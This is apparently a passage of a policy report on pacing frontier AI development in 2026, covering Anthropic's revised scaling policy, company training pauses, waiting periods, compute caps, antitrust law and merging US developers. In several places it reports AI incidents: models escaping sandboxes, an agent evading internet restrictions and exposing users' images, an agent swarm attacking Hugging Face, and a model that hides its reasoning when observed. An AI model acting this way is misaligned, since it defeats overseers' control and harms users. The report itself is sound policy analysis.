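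Given the leads measured in 2026, the lead condition would seldom apply. It does not specify how many months make a lead significant, but a company that is usually eight weeks ahead can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, especially when its rivals wait months to release their best models. Anthropic also judges its own lead, and the delay ends when it decides the lead is gone.

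Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall risk depends on all developers. It argues in the policy that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could implement some of the safeguards for later levels alone. RAND, in a report on protecting models from theft, had called its highest security standard "currently not possible".

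Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now commits itself to safety only when it is in the lead, and that nothing in the policy stops it from releasing an unsafe model. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, thought dropping the old commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps moved governments to act, but a report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

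Critics and defenders also disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied in a comment that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. According to Williams and Freund, the escape clause in the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. They found that from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

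Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The lead condition creates a similar incentive for Anthropic to conclude that its lead is small, since it is then free to continue.

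In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July, its policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. The policy permits a pause in a close race but does not promise one.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies stopped parts of their work several times in the second half of 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company used a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI wrote in *Path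 to Astra* in September that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until August 28.

In the same month, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models train) for several weeks, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI's September pause was much broader. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had halted the run in which the latest incident occurred and would also stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all other operation of them with tools. The Chinese site ifeng Tech, in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), relays TechCrunch's account of the causes. An agent in training had found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. Other incidents involved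 unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
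| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

These pauses show that a company in a close race will stop some of its work for weeks, which sceptics had reason to doubt. They are weaker evidence that a company would carry out the roadmap's plan. OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, and used the time to repair its restrictions and monitoring. A company following the roadmap would have to choose when to stop, perhaps with nothing visibly wrong, and stay stopped until it had solved a research problem. If it were losing money and customers during the pause,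 it would also be tempted to accept the easiest fix that let it resume.

The effect on rivals is harder to establish. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, the same week as OpenAI's broad pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. But companies train models well before they release them. A rival that slowed its research in September would have had less to release months later, so we cannot tell from these dates whether any did.

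Public statements give little sign that one company's pause led another to slow down. In August, a PYMNTS headline described Meta as accelerating while OpenAI braked. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes a late November essay in which OpenAI said its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, though it did not quantify that harm. OpenAI also said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

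Anthropic says it has already given up part of a lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, quotes an October statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic was several months ahead, its lead was much longer than public releases suggested. But holding Mythos back added time for safety work only if Anthropic also delayed building the next model.

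### What Anthropic's November steps delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The Japanese news site Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Small-scale research continues, and Anthropic will extend the delay if the improvements are not good enough by January.

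Anthropic also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. As an experiment, it began waiting 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, researchers may still use the model for safety and security work if they have confirmed that it is safe to run inside the company.

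Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic kept a 14-day waiting period in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

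The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of the research continues. Researchers keep improving their methods with the models they have, and the January run benefits from those improvements. They lose only the new model's help for those six weeks. If that made their research 5 to 7 percent slower, they would lose two to three days.

A waiting period, by contrast, affects every new generation. A simplified calculation shows how the delay builds up. Suppose research runs m times as fast as it would without AI, and that m depends on the best model researchers may use. With a waiting period of w days, they always work with the model they finished w days ago. If w is short compared with the time m takes to rise, the total delay by the time research has sped up from m₁ to m₂ is about

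delay = w × ln(m₂ / m₁).

With a 14-day wait, the delay reaches two weeks once research runs 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and four weeks once it runs 7.4 times as fast. These speeds are illustrative and do not come from the AI Futures Project's model, but they show why a rule that causes almost no delay today could cause weeks of delay later, and why Lifland's estimate is larger for the later milestone.

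Lifland warns that his estimates for waiting periods are the medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of postponing pretraining. The 14-day estimate also depends on Anthropic keeping the rule when it becomes expensive. For longer waits, he assumed that the rule covered every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. Anthropic's actual rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company following it could keep making smaller improvements and using them immediately.

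If the leader starts with a typical lead of eight weeks and only its rival ignores the rule, the two-week and four-week delays leave it about six weeks ahead when AI research is fully automated and four weeks ahead when most white-collar work is. It can therefore wait 14 days on its own and stay ahead. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, any wait longer than about four weeks would use up the whole lead by the later milestone. A company would be overtaken if it alone adopted the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

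Lifland's estimate leaves out some of what Anthropic gains from postponing pretraining. Nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet, so six weeks of security work before training starts may be worth more than the same work afterwards. Anthropic also has to make any changes to the training data before pretraining. The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to prepare its next model, even if it gives the world only two or three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive.

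Outsiders cannot check either measure. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. But before the essay appeared, Anthropic had already told investors, in the October 26 prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this sceptical author believes that Anthropic did move something.

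### Leading by example

A leader might also improve safety without stopping, by raising its rivals' standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice and publishes its methods. The practice attracts employees and customers, and competitors copy it to avoid losing them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice afterward.

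Some practices appear to spread this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done so, and say that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI made the same promise.

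The recruitment story is weaker evidence than the frameworks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. He also says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. A rival could likewise make the same promise without providing all the access that would make it valuable.

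A company's example can also lower standards at other companies. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in its place.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A better model gives rivals methods to imitate and a reason to spend more. Mowshowitz therefore sees Anthropic as drawing others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers even Anthropic's own practices inadequate for superintelligence.

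Whether a leader's example is worth accelerating the field depends on how much more influence the company has in first place than in second. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying in front. It is also in tension with Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause commitment, that a careful company loses its ability to do safety research if others overtake it. A company just behind the frontier might keep much of its influence while accelerating the field less. Nobody has measured either effect, and when Amodei cites Anthropic's record, he does not separate what its example achieved from what public pressure and new laws would have achieved anyway.

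The practices that rivals have copied so far have barely slowed them. They wrote frameworks and admitted evaluators, but no rival is known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic did. Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI proposed both limits on how far AI may surpass people and common standards to keep careful companies from falling behind. ifeng Tech notes that the proposal was less specific than Anthropic's and did not mention government. OpenAI also suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that it is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for OpenAI to ask for common rules, but there is no sign that it made OpenAI willing to slow down further without them.

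## What a national lead buys while domestic companies keep racing

The United States was roughly seven months ahead of China in 2026, but no American company could use those months for safety work while American companies were racing one another. If the leading company pauses development, its nearest domestic rival soon passes it and takes over what remains of the lead over China. That rival faces the same problem if it pauses, because it also has a domestic competitor close behind.

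An American rival can trigger the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety rules, however far behind the best Chinese developer is. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. 80,000 Hours also points to commercial pressure, since each week that a company holds back, a rival may release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

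When OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, the United States is still as far ahead of China as before. The government could therefore make all the companies slow down together and use several months of the seven-month lead for safety.

### The officials' case against slowing down

American officials have mostly treated the lead as something to protect. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports David Sacks's warning that overregulation could hand the lead to China. Sacks's remark that "every month counts" follows the same reasoning. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

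The argument behind these remarks is serious. If the first country with much more capable AI gained a lasting military or economic advantage, losing the race could do more harm than a few months of extra safety work would prevent. Seven months is a small lead, and outsiders can measure it only to within a month or two. If a law slowed American companies more than Congress expected, repealing it might take longer than seven months. A rule for all American companies also puts all seven months at risk, whereas a pause by one company shortens the national lead by only about two.

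However, none of these remarks specifies how long a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. If seven months is too short a lead to use up, an official could say the same of eighteen, since a longer lead is more valuable to whoever holds it. On this reasoning, the country would never use its lead for safety, however long it became.

Talk of winning may also make agreements harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all. Both players can pause, both can race, both can want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader can pause while the laggard speeds up. Increasing the winner's advantage shrinks the range of cases in which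 an agreement is rational more than any other change does. Trump and Bessent speak as though that advantage were total. If they are exaggerating, they are making a deal with China look worse than it is.

In September, however, Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), that their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and don't need anyone's permission. He argued that trading some power for reliability is good business, because customers avoid unpredictable models and the companies face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He suspected that the companies were using safety to get regulation that suited them.

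This advice fits awkwardly with his earlier warning. If both leading companies slow down by a month, the country loses about as much of its lead as if a law had required it. Sacks could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown as soon as China gets close, while a law takes longer to change. But that is an objection to rigid rules written with the help of the companies they govern, and it would apply whatever the size of the lead.

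The duopoly is also less secure than he suggests. Google led Epoch AI's index as recently as late 2025. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, they would stay ahead only until Google or another developer caught up. Meta does not seem ready to slow down with them. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* that alignment can limit how fast Meta scales up "as we get closer to the frontier", which leaves Meta free to catch up before it slows down.

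Sacks dismissed the idea that the companies need relief from antitrust law. Yet in the same post he recommended that the two companies simply agree not to build superintelligence, and antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing on what they will produce.

### Amodei's proposal for democratic coordination

Amodei wants the companies to slow down together while the United States stays ahead. In June 2026 he called for government power to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On September 12 he published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test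 and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Under his plan, each company admits independent evaluators. This requires no agreement with competitors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do it. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Of these measures, only the limits on progress would use some of the national lead.

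According to Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed the plan for companies considering such an agreement, the limits might cover the compute used for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The firm says companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before the company developed it further.

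Amodei writes that developers could coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Keeping the commercial advantage is plausible, because companies that all slow down by the same amount stay in the same order. But the national lead would survive only a limited delay. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but if Chinese developers continue at full speed, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay, or nine with ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models. An extra year would require a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement with China.

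The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down while also widening its lead through chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security. The two aims are compatible if those measures lengthen the lead before the companies use it up. But his timetable depends on the extra months, and he cannot count on them until the measures work.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to the same article, and by the next day Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". The endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular limit. The companies could try to write the limits themselves, but that might be illegal.

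### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

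A pacing agreement could count as a limit on output, because the companies would be restricting how fast they produce better models. Holland & Knight think a safety justification probably wouldn't make the agreement legal if a court decided that its only purpose was to restrict production.

Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition is dangerous. AI companies would come close to making that claim, since their reason for an agreement is that racing makes AI unsafe. They would have a better chance if they presented their agreement as a safety standard, which courts generally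 judge under the rule of reason. But to help with pacing, the standard would still have to slow the companies down.

Holland & Knight compares two ways to frame an agreement. Companies might promise to slow capability development together, or to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second agreement is much easier to defend in court, but it would not slow the race between companies.

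The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint ventures from antitrust liability. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. AI companies could use the Act to study alignment together or to develop shared safety tests. But its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. The Act therefore probably would not protect an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to do less capability research of their own.

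Amodei acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where he suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Mediation without a waiver would be legally risky. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this informal approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised such approval.

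Companies would therefore need a safe harbour, a law that protects specified conduct from liability. It would have to cover the limit on pace as well as any joint research, and block suits by customers, smaller competitors and state governments, since a federal promise not to prosecute would not bind them. In return, Congress could require a public body to approve each limit, and could exclude agreements on prices, customers or hiring from the protection. Without such conditions, it would be hard to answer Sacks's charge that the companies want to form a cartel.

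Congress could avoid the problem by ordering every company to slow down, because companies that separately obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law. Amodei took this approach in his November essay, which outlines federal legislation.

### What a binding rule could limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack measures that its supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that it might not bring. There are now fairly detailed proposals for three kinds of rule. Amodei's outline includes a waiting period and a power to block models that are too capable for their safeguards. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes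 this method in detail. The delays below are the Project's own estimates. An "intelligence explosion" is the very rapid progress that might follow once AI does most AI research.

| Rule | Proposed setting | Estimated delay | What inspectors have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build later ones | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Whether a use of the model counts as capability research |
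| Compute cap | At most 15 percent of compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Which computing jobs make AI more capable |
| Block on unproven models | No training or deployment above a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Depends on the evidence | Whether the evidence shows that the model is safe enough |

**Waiting periods.** Amodei proposes that a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should not be used to improve later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During a waiting period, a company would lose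 only the newest model's help and could still use older models.

Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027, and his estimates for these longer waits are as uncertain as those for Anthropic's voluntary wait. A longer wait causes slightly less delay per day. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14 days, and a proportional delay to the automation of white-collar work would be four to six months, but Lifland estimates three and a half to five. The delay is smaller because the wait slows capability growth, so the model researchers have to use is less far behind the newest one than it would be if capabilities grew at full speed.

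A national lead of seven months could cover this delay. If Chinese developers kept the same pace, the United States would still be about five months ahead when AI research became fully automated, and two to three and a half months ahead when AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The leading company could keep its place because its domestic rivals would be waiting too.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives further reasons to favor waiting periods. They have the largest effect if AI speeds up research dramatically, which is the most dangerous case. People who doubt this will happen can accept the rule because they expect it to be a small burden. The public might also get to use a model before its developer uses it for AI research, so outsiders could notice its faults. A wait also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share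 its goals.

The Project suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. American researchers would then have to use models nine months old, while Chinese researchers could use their own newest models, which are currently about seven months behind the American frontier. The Chinese researchers would therefore have better AI assistants, though the Americans would still have far more compute.

**Compute caps.** Larsen and Dean want each company to log every computing job, work out which jobs contribute to capability, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. After a cut, capability research gets 19 percent and serving customers gets 51 percent. The cap need not ruin the company, because it can sell more of what its existing models produce while it builds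 better ones more slowly.

Larsen and Dean call their one-year estimate rough and think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to establish a more durable policy. But a year is about five months longer than the national lead can cover if China keeps its speed. The AI Futures Project argues that China would slow down too, because its developers would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited inputs such as compute. A strict cap therefore depends on how Chinese developers respond much more than a 60-to-90-day wait does.

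A company could get around a cap by labelling capability research as safety research. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes setting aside a share of compute, perhaps a quarter, for safety work and requiring companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would then be using its own compute on research that its competitors could also use. Companies might also pay outsiders to generate training data, so the Project would ban them from buying AI-generated data.

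**Blocking models without safety evidence.** *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei mentioned compute limits in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer and don't just slow the companies down. The government could stop an internal training run as well as a release, which Parekh describes as close to a licence to train.

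The AI Futures Project accepts much of the case for judging risk directly. *How to pace the US frontier* says that a well-run version would be better than a compute cap, which gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak. Regulators who judged risk directly could save the delay for when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research, for the same reason that a leading company should slow down late. In the Project's example, a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and risk limits reduce it to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest how much the Project thinks a country could gain by using its lead well and how much danger would remain.

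The dispute with Amodei is about whether anyone can run such a system now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Evaluators would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. Westover also argues that planning to stop just short of a dangerous model is risky because it relies on being able to stop at the last moment. A company's methods could be stolen before then, even if it never used the model.

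OpenAI's Astra shows how hard safety evidence is to interpret. 80,000 Hours reports that the model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator with the power to block Astra would have had to decide whether that uncertainty was enough reason to do so. If companies had to prove their models safe, the regulator would have had to block Astra, but it might then also block every capable model for longer than the national lead lasts, which Westover also lists as a danger.

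A rule that depends on evaluators' judgement is also more open to accusations of bias. Sacks claims that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Whether or not he is right, an auditor who counts computing jobs has less room for favouritism than one who decides whether a rival's model is safe.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree less about the other parts of his outline. Lifland supports the power to block models, though he expects disputes over how to use it, and wants a longer waiting period. Of the rules proposed so far, a waiting period of a few months has the best chance of turning part of the present national lead into time for safety work. It doesn't require proof that a model is safe, and most of its effect comes late. But it would give perhaps two to five months, and only if companies couldn't get around it by advancing in many steps,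 each too small to count as a significantly better model.

### What exists in December 2026

No American law yet requires frontier developers to slow down together. The closest thing to a common agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These may help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they do not limit how fast it develops AI. NDTV Profit described the Accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

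The Accord is not an antitrust waiver either. After *Socony-Vacuum*, companies could not safely assume that a president's signature on a voluntary document allowed them to agree on a slower pace. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the Department states whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, but the letter does not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. In December 2024, the Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Holland & Knight advises involving the government and possibly seeking a safe harbour from Congress.

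Congress has more ambitious proposals before it than Amodei's. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Even Amodei's milder proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Parekh expects more activity after January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but the president, who has made winning the race his priority, would have to sign it.

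States could act before Congress does. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he offers his principles to state legislatures too. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, which addresses Sacks's complaint that regulatory approval would replace product liability. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. California already has a frontier AI law, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based there, so a California waiting period could cover most of the leading developers. The administration would probably challenge it in court, because Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws.

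## Merging domestic developers into one project

If a law slows several competing companies, regulators have to catch each one that tries to evade it. Consolidation would remove this competition by combining several domestic frontier developers, or their compute, into one project. Without domestic rivals, the project could pause to work on safety for as long as the whole national lead lasts. It would also have the chips of every company that joined, so it might pull further ahead of China and have more time for safety later.

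Ending the domestic race through a merger gives no more time than a rule that binds every company, because the lead over China limits how long development can stop either way. The argument for merging companies instead of regulating them therefore depends mostly on how much pooled compute would add to that lead and on whether regulation would work.

### Who would merge, and why

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, with the companies acting much like defence contractors. He assumed no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies on its own. He also thought a lead of one to two years, rather than one to two months, would make a real difference to safety.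 The lead measured in 2026 falls between those two ranges.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, presents the merger as an emergency measure. In its slowdown ending, China has already merged its leading developers when the US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their compute sold to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. The leader can then spend time on safer models without losing to China. This assumes that the government knows which company is in front, that the others hand over their chips quickly, and that whoever runs the enlarged project wants to use the time for safety.

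Companies could also merge voluntarily. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

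The clause assumes that one careful project is clearly ahead. When the leading companies are about eight weeks apart, OpenAI would probably be about as likely as its rival to succeed within two years, so it could always say that no rival was clearly ahead. OpenAI also decides whether a rival's values are good enough. If it joined forces with Anthropic, for example, Google could still overtake them both while they stopped. An agreement to stop competing would also raise the antitrust problems described above.

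OpenAI may no longer intend to keep the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside. The Charter was still on its website in June, however, with the clause intact. OpenAI now says it expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but this does not commit it to helping a rival. Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". That view implies avoiding a single project.

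### What pooled compute adds to the lead

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Two weeks later, the research organisation Forethought published a detailed analysis of such plans, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The paper starts from the idea that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a country with a larger lead can slow down later.

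Pooling would speed up research by less than the increase in compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, the leader's jump from 20 to 50 percent of the world's compute in *AI 2027* would make its research about 1.6 times as fast.

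An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a lead. Suppose American developers are twelve months of ordinary work away from a dangerous model, and China is seven months behind them. In each case below, the Americans stop just short of the dangerous level and wait until China reaches it. Speeds are relative to each country's speed without a merger.

| Case | American speed | Chinese speed | Americans stop (month) | China arrives (month) | Length of stop (months) |
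|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies under a common rule | 1 | 1 | 12 | 19 | 7 |
| American merger | 1.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 19 | 11.5 |
| American merger, slowed by bureaucracy | 1.2 | 1 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| Both countries merge | 1.6 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| Both merge, American project slowed by bureaucracy | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

If everything goes well, merging lengthens the stop from 7 months to 11.5. China still arrives in month 19, so the total time is unchanged, but researchers spend more of it with a model close to the dangerous one, which is when safety work is most useful. The project also has that model 4.5 months sooner, which makes things worse if the project then fails to stop.

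If China responds to the merger by working just 30 percent faster, the stop is about as long as it would have been without it, and China arrives more than four months earlier.

### How China might respond

Davidson and Hadshar think an American merger would probably prompt China to speed up, perhaps by merging its own developers, which it might do faster and more efficiently than the United States. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

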